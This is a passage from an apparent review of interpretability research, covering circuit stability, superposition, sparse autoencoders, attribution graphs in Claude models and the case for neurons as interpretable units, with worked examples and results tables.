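Chen and colleagues also removed each of their two circuits from the model, and accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. This shows the edges matter, though the search had selected them partly for that effect. It also means the circuits aren't independent backups for each other. With the first removed, at least 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges were still in place, yet the model failed. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with what the second circuit can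 do alone.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times, keeping the edges that recur, and testing each circuit on the other conditions before claiming that two mechanisms differ. They leave open whether circuits made of learned features would vary as much.

### Circuits with stability guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, responded to the instability by turning repeated extraction into a formal guarantee. Their method works with any search algorithm:

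1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the search on what is left. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Include an edge if the searches choose it with a frequency reliably above a threshold τ, such as 95%.
3. Exclude an edge if the searches reject it equally often.
4. For any other edge, make no decision and leave it out of the circuit.

Anani and colleagues proved that, with 99.9% confidence, the decisions in steps 2 and 3 stay the same for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

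r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Covering five changes at the same τ requires deleting about 89% of the examples each time, so the dataset must be large enough for the search to succeed on the remaining 11%.

With EAP-IG as the search method in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the best accuracy of the ordinary ones with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. Many of the edges that EAP-IG normally includes must therefore depend on the particular examples. The certified IOI circuit still contained about 13% of the model's edges, far more than the circuits that ACDC or DiscoGP found.

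The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not to the search algorithm, the replacement values or the target size of the circuit. An algorithm that returned the same arbitrary edges every time would be stable, so researchers still have to test whether a certified circuit is faithful. Two search methods could also produce certified circuits for the same behaviour with largely different edges.

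## From components to learned features, 2022 to 2025

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them. From 2022, many researchers stopped treating heads and neurons as the basic parts of a circuit, because a single head or neuron often has several unrelated functions. They turned to features, which are directions in a model's activations that each seem to represent one concept. A second network, trained on those activations, learns the directions. Circuits made of features are easier to interpret, and in some cases researchers changed a model's answer predictably by swapping one group of features for another. But the features capture only part of what a model computes, and on several practical tasks they have done no better than simpler methods.

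### Parts with several unrelated jobs

The work on the Mary and John sentence had already shown that induction heads can do more than continue repeated text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives this variety of roles as a reason to analyze models in parts smaller than heads and whole MLP layers.

Neurons are the obvious smaller part, but many are polysemantic: they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a circuit diagram includes such a neuron, a reader can't tell which of its meanings matters on a given prompt, and ablating the neuron disturbs all of them.

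In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) examined a possible explanation called superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap does little harm if few concepts are present at once. That condition seems plausible for language, since most words in a text have nothing to do with, for example, Martin Luther King.

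### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two dimensions in which to store three concepts, each either present (1) or absent (0). It can give each concept a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The stored vector h is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. To read concept i, the model computes the dot product wᵢ · h and sets any negative result to zero. The dot product of two different directions here is −0.5, so each concept interferes with the reading of the other two.

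| Concepts present | Stored vector | Dot products | Values read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, because setting negative values to zero removes the interference. Two concepts that occur together are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out completely.

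The alternative is to store two concepts at right angles and ignore the third, which gives a squared error of 1 whenever the third is present. If each concept occurs independently 1% of the time, ignoring one gives an average error of 0.01, while overlapping all three gives about 0.00015. If each occurs half the time, the averages are 0.5 and 0.56. Superposition therefore reduces the error only when concepts are rare.

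If the two dimensions are neurons, the first neuron's value changes when any of the three concepts appears. That neuron is polysemantic, even though each concept has its own direction.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on a similar problem:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the concepts, h is the smaller stored vector, x′ is the network's attempt to recover x, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five concepts and two dimensions, a network trained on concepts that were always present stored only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more concepts than they had dimensions.

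These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but the researchers used artificial data designed to contain many rare concepts. They say it is "very unclear" how far the results generalise to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition, because they can have another cause. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also treats polysemanticity and superposition as related but distinct.

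They explain this with the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common contexts, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

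### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

If a model does use superposition, its concepts have directions, but researchers don't know which ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. Bricken and colleagues used this version, where x is a vector of activations from the model:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a longer list of feature activations f. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the columns of W_d, each of which is one feature's direction. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total activation of the features, so that only a few are active at a time. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because otherwise the network could reduce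 the second penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Researchers name its features afterwards, mostly by reading the texts that activate them.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the features match the model's own concepts. In the two-dimensional example, the first and second concepts together produce the vector (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with the three correct directions needs a total activation of 2 to rebuild it. With a fourth feature pointing along that vector, it needs only 1. If the two concepts often occur together, the sparsity penalty can therefore favour an extra feature for the pair.

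*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Recovering features from real language models may be easier or harder, but the result shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

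### Features in a one-layer model and in Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. According to a summary of their paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, separate features represented DNA sequences, legal language, web requests and Hebrew text, among other things.

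One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated this feature. The share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the feature also affected the model's output.

Someone looking only at neurons would have missed the Arabic script feature. When the researchers checked the 20 texts that most activated each neuron in the layer, they found only one example of Arabic script in total. The neuron whose activity most resembled the feature's responded to many non-English languages. An autoencoder trained on a second model, with different random starting weights, found a very similar feature (correlation 0.91), which makes it less likely that the feature was an accident of one training run.

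The researchers chose features like this for close study because a computer can easily check whether text is in Arabic script. Most features are harder to test. The researchers also looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, but didn't find a satisfactory one.

In 2024, Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model in commercial use. The work became widely known through Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which the researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, which made the model keep bringing up the bridge. This was good evidence that autoencoders could find recognisable features in a large model, but a list of features doesn't show how the model uses them together.

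### Applying circuit search to features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, connected features into circuits by reusing the earlier search methods. They trained autoencoders for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They could then write each of these vectors as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε

where vᵢ is a feature's direction, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Both the features and the errors became nodes in the graph. The researchers estimated each node's effect with the version of attribution patching used in EAP-IG, taking ten steps.

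They tested the method on subject–verb agreement. In one type of sentence, the model must continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do", matching the verb to "athlete" and not to the nearer "managers". They measured faithfulness on a scale from 0, the score with every node mean-ablated, to 1, the score of the whole model. They left out the earliest layers, which respond to particular words that might not appear in the test sentences.

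Across four types of sentence, fewer than 100 feature nodes recovered more than half of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. Removing a few feature nodes destroyed the model's performance, but it took the removal of hundreds of neurons to do the same damage. People also rated the features as easier to interpret than the neurons.

The comparison overstates the advantage of features for two reasons. First, an error node counts as one node but can carry a whole vector of unexplained information, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Second, the "neurons" included single coordinates of the residual stream. There is no reason to expect these to be meaningful because, as Elhage and colleagues had pointed out, rotating all the coordinates of such a space and adjusting the neighbouring weights leaves the model's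 behaviour unchanged. The result is therefore weaker evidence about true MLP neurons, which researchers later found easier to interpret than many had assumed.

For the sentence about the athlete, Marks and colleagues examined a circuit of 86 nodes by hand. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural. Others detected the phrase between the subject and its verb, which helped move that information to the end of the phrase. A third group promoted singular or plural verbs. This explanation is much more specific than a list of heads, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the model's performance on these sentences depended on nodes outside it.

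The researchers also automatically sorted ordinary texts into thousands of groups and found a circuit for each. In one group, sequences such as "A3 … A" were followed by "4". The circuit for this seemingly single behaviour combined features for counting upwards with narrow induction features that recognised the pattern "A3 … A". Features can therefore help show when one circuit contains several mechanisms, which is hard to see in a circuit made of heads.

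### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used features to change how a classifier generalises. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore do well by recognising gender alone.

Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the feature circuit that the classifier uses on its training data.
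2. Read each feature's top texts and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same data with those features still removed.

The researchers judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, a gender accuracy of 50% means the classifier's answers reveal nothing about gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

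| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the dependence on gender and, with further training, almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The neuron version did worse, even though the researchers used balanced labels to choose its 55 neurons. They used the labels because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

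In a 2025 online discussion, Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still thinks the experiment usefully shows that a person who knows about an unwanted cue can remove it without labelled examples that separate that cue from the intended one. That seems right, but the success of the simpler method weakens the case for using features to do this.

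Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also match autoencoders at spotting unwanted cues in data. They note that SHIFT and other early successes each studied a single example, and that some used weaker comparisons than others.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer computed them. Because an MLP layer is nonlinear, the effect of a feature before it on a feature after it depends on everything else that enters the layer. Transcoders avoid this problem by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, again using a few active features at a time, so researchers can use a transcoder in place of the layer.

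In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a cross-layer version. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

a(l) = σ(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σₖ W_dec(k→l) a(k), for k = 1 to l

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) is the list of active features, and ŷ(l) is the predicted MLP output. One feature can replace a chain of near-identical features in successive layers, which shortens the resulting diagrams. The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

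When the researchers replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the modified model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the score. Still, errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the replacement can't simply be used in place of the original model.

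To study a particular prompt, researchers add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, and fix the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

The benefit is that features now affect one another linearly. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

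A(s→t) = a(s) w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the paths between them. Adding up all the contributions to a feature gives its input exactly. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. They then group related features by hand.

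### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might find Texas first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contained signs of both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together activated features that promote "Austin".

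The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions in Claude itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and Claude named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features that promote capitals, Claude's answer wasn't a capital.

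In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and switched on the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento". If the model had used only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, swapping the state features should not have produced the capital of California.

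Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Setting features to negative activations may exaggerate how much the model normally depends on them, as in Yona and colleagues' experiments. Lindsey and colleagues also sometimes needed stronger interventions when they swapped in places that weren't American states. But *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, so the two-step route probably isn't specific to Claude or to one set of features.

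Unlike a ROME edit, the swap changes the activations in one run and not the weights. The model gives its usual answer to the next prompt about Dallas, so the swap can't correct a stored fact unless someone repeats it on every run.

When Lindsey and colleagues changed a model's features, the model carried the change forward into the next step of its reasoning. ROME usually failed to achieve this in Zhong and colleagues' tests of multi-step questions. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Lindsey and colleagues changed the features that the second step already used, in an example they had studied closely.

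Attribution graphs also support the earlier work on single facts. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found two largely separate routes in the 18-layer model. Features for "plays" and "sport" promoted many sports, while features for Jordan promoted basketball. Suppressing either group greatly lowered the score for "basketball" but had less effect on the other group. Chughtai and colleagues had found much the same by examining heads and MLP layers.

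### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even the graphs for those examples show only a small part of the model's computation.

One reason is that the method holds the attention weights fixed. For example, the model completes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that information from the first "Sally" reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to that word. It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", the main step in an induction head. The Mary and John sentence should cause the same difficulty. Its S-inhibition heads work mostly by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph could show the model copying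 "Mary" without explaining why it copied that name.

Reconstruction errors hide other steps. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%. Some of what it misses appears in the graphs as error nodes, which affect later features but have no inputs and no readable meaning. In one test, the researchers used garbled spelling to ask the model to write malicious code. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request and refused it.

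Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, although many features promoted "during" in some contexts. Larger dictionaries made features narrower still. Grouping features by hand gets around this on one prompt, but different members of a group may be active on the next, which makes it hard to tell whether the mechanism is the same on both.

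A transcoder can reconstruct accurately while using a different mechanism from the original model. In a comparison about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. If the original model also has the chain, the shorter graph is easier to read but shows the wrong steps.

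The researchers checked for such differences by making the same change in the replacement and in the model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby steps than for long chains.

### Testing features against simpler methods

If features are the concepts a model uses, they should be useful for practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use them to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one place in the model.

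They expected that a classifier using only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so would do better on unfamiliar prompts. The test included new attempts to get around the model's safeguards and harmless requests about harmful-looking text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single feature could fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could fit it and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

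The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction lost information relevant to the task. This may be the study's most important result for circuits, because a feature that the autoencoder never learned can't appear in a graph.

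The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, partly because of other groups' negative results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. The team still considered autoencoders useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and had used them to find accidental formatting differences in its own training data.

Marks objected that even a perfect set of features might not beat a linear probe at this task. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the features are. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the size of the gap was still evidence against the features, and that the team had changed its priorities because of many results, not just this one. Marks's objection is fair for the classifiers with few features, but it doesn't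 explain why the probe did worse on the reconstruction, since that probe could use every feature at once.

### Another look at the Mary and John task

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026), Moghadasi and Ghaderi used features to investigate why GPT-2 small sometimes fails at indirect object identification. They gave the model 300 sentences like the Mary and John example, then used 24,576 features of the residual stream just before layer 8 (counting from zero) to compare the sentences where it succeeded with those where it failed.

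The feature that differed most between the two groups was about 56 times as active on failures. It was automatically labeled as a feature for cryptographic keys. It was almost inactive except when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with that object and on 19 of the other 255.

This suggested that the model might be confusing house keys with encryption keys, and that this disrupted its choice of name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this explanation in three ways. First, they ablated the feature at every position in the 45 sentences. The number of correct answers fell from three to two, so removing the supposed cause didn't help.

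Second, they trained classifiers to predict failure. A classifier using the 100 most distinctive features scored 0.927 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and one using the raw residual stream scored 0.929. The features made the signal easier to describe but added no predictive power. Third, they repeated the analysis on newly generated sets of sentences. In all five sets, the model failed on at least 75% of the sentences with keys, but this feature ranked first only in the original set.

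The ablation rules out only the simplest explanation. Several features might cause the failures together, or the cause might lie in an earlier layer. Without these checks, though, researchers could easily have mistaken a strong correlation and a convincing label for a mechanism.

The study mainly added to what is known about the model's behaviour on the task. One of the objects used in these sentences lowers accuracy by more than 80 percentage points, though researchers had treated the objects as interchangeable. The scoring may explain part of this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as correct only if the model's next word was the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the scores of the two names. If the model continues "gave the keys to" with "the", it fails the newer test even if it still ranks "Mary" above "John".

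## Neurons or learned features as the units of a circuit, 2023 to 2026

Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons with better tools. They found that neurons can form circuits about as small as feature circuits, and that a short description often predicts what a neuron does. They also showed in more detail how a model recalls a fact. Many neurons contribute to the answer, and most of them represent something related to the fact. It's less clear whether anyone could understand a whole large model this way, and two leading laboratories have stopped making that their main goal.

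### Why researchers gave up on neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three observations that had turned researchers away from neurons. A single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. The way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. And some computations, including the recall of facts, seem to involve many neurons at once.

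Much of the evidence for the first observation dates from 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used language models to write descriptions of neurons, and the descriptions often fitted poorly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls that only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

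### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues found that circuits for subject–verb agreement needed far more units when built from neurons than when built from features. Arora and colleagues later found that two choices of method explained most of this gap.

Earlier comparisons of neurons with learned features treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues used the actual neurons. The layer's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning meanings with neurons during training, but not with output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

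The second choice was how to score each neuron's importance. Integrated gradients take several passes through the model and can be inaccurate in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which needs only one backward pass:

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

v(x) is the neuron's activation on the original sentence, v(x′) is its activation on the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural, and m is the logit difference between the two verb forms. RelP takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. The copy freezes the attention weights, the divisor in layer normalisation, and the sigmoid part of the activation function SiLU(x) = x · sigmoid(x).

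A single SiLU shows why freezing the sigmoid helps. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, more than the output. With the sigmoid frozen at 0.88, input times gradient equals the output, 1.76. Attributions calculated this way add up correctly from layer to layer.

Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them did nearly as much damage as removing every neuron. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller, even though the researchers counted the autoencoders' error terms as single nodes. Because neurons are already part of the model, neuron circuits have no error nodes, and researchers don't have to train a second network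 to find the neurons.

They also repeated the test in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons handled particular steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer. Researchers can therefore find and control this intermediate step without a learned dictionary.

RelP freezes the attention weights, so, like attribution graphs, it can't explain where attention heads read from. Arora and colleagues did, however, run their final tests on the original model. Subject–verb agreement in template sentences is also an easy case. A circuit of 200 neurons is useful to a human reader only if the neurons make sense.

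### One main job per neuron

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons have one main job. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

Neurons have poles because Qwen3 and many other current models use gated MLP layers. In these, a neuron's activation is the product of two parts:

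a = SiLU(g · x)(u · x)

The neuron adds a times w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is its column of the layer's last matrix. SiLU is close to zero for negative inputs, so the neuron is mostly active when g · x is positive. The activation then has the same sign as u · x, so the neuron adds a positive multiple of w on some inputs and a negative multiple on others. Cammarata counts these as two poles and describes each separately.

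According to Cammarata, most of what looked like a mixture of unrelated functions comes from recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gains related functions as it develops. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also responded in cases that seemed unrelated, but often the next word in these cases was "boat". The tool missed this because it analysed only the preceding text.

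Cammarata also disputes the older evidence from image models, some of which came from Cammarata's own work. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size. Smaller versions of the improved network had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, and larger versions had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If a lack of space led small networks to use superposition, their neurons should have responded to unrelated things instead.

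*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is openly an informal essay and a working hypothesis, and Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on the treatment of weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". The second choice matters a lot, because someone who finds the "iy" neuron in a circuit diagram still has to work out whether it stands for two letters or for home repairs, even if the two are historically connected. Recursive generalisation may explain why a neuron has several meanings without making it much easier to use.

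In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like DeepSeek-V3, this is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses a few MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. For each neuron in the study, they looked at which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, and grouped the cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

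They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model that had read the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
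- Using the description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, since random text seldom mentions a neuron's topic. The third is more impressive, because a description that fitted only the examples it came from would be unlikely to produce a new record. But the second covers only strong activations, and the descriptions are least precise for weak ones.

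In the post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these techniques would work on those companies' unpublished architectures. The writer also notes that one original purpose of this research was to predict how models behave in situations unlike their training data. A description that predicts a neuron's activity well on ordinary text could still fail in those situations.

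### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues also reported that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that this figure came from a single model and repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

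| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share falls while the number rises because larger models have so many more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million, roughly 36 times the 37,000 in the smallest.

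These numbers are compatible with the circuits of about 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that determine which of two verb forms the model predicts. They held the rest at their average values, which preserved everything the test sentences had in common. The figures in the table are for the far larger task of keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact with every other neuron set to zero.

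inneratom-ai also found that the original 7.8% was too favourable. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, although a ranking of all the neurons together would have needed only 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron in an expert only receives the tokens that the router sends there. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hadn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

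The reply's evidence doesn't fully support its title. The reply counts the neurons that matter but doesn't test whether they are readable, and inneratom-ai had not yet carried out a planned study of Cammarata's 90% claim. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token, and each could still have a clear function. But nobody could read them all, so a researcher explaining a particular behaviour still needs a method such as RelP to find the few that matter for it.

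### Reading what a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons cover what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron's output vector w does to the model's predictions.

The main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It makes "John" more likely when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This is one simple effect on the output, even though the neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and the Bible when judged by its inputs. An automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John at all.

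Geva and colleagues had interpreted neurons' outputs by multiplying them by the unembedding matrix, which works badly in early layers. Shone and Dunlap used a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here record how small changes in the residual stream at one layer affect what comes later. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one matrix per layer.

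An average can be misleading if a vector's effect depends on the context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients. Their improved version sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In effect, this mostly discards the clusters that give poor results.

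Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This answers the second old objection, because researchers can compare neurons from different layers if the layers share roughly the same directions.

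The 1% figure is a less direct answer to the first objection, that a neuron fires on unrelated texts. The John neuron does this, but Shone and Dunlap show that it matters less than it seemed, because the neuron can add the same thing in both texts. That is probably the more useful fact for someone following a circuit towards its output, though the unrelated inputs are still a problem for someone who wants to use a neuron to detect a topic.

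### How a fact is spread over neurons

The third objection was that facts involve too many neurons to follow. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually did have to switch off many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model reached the answer through several interpretable paths. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but can still be interpreted.

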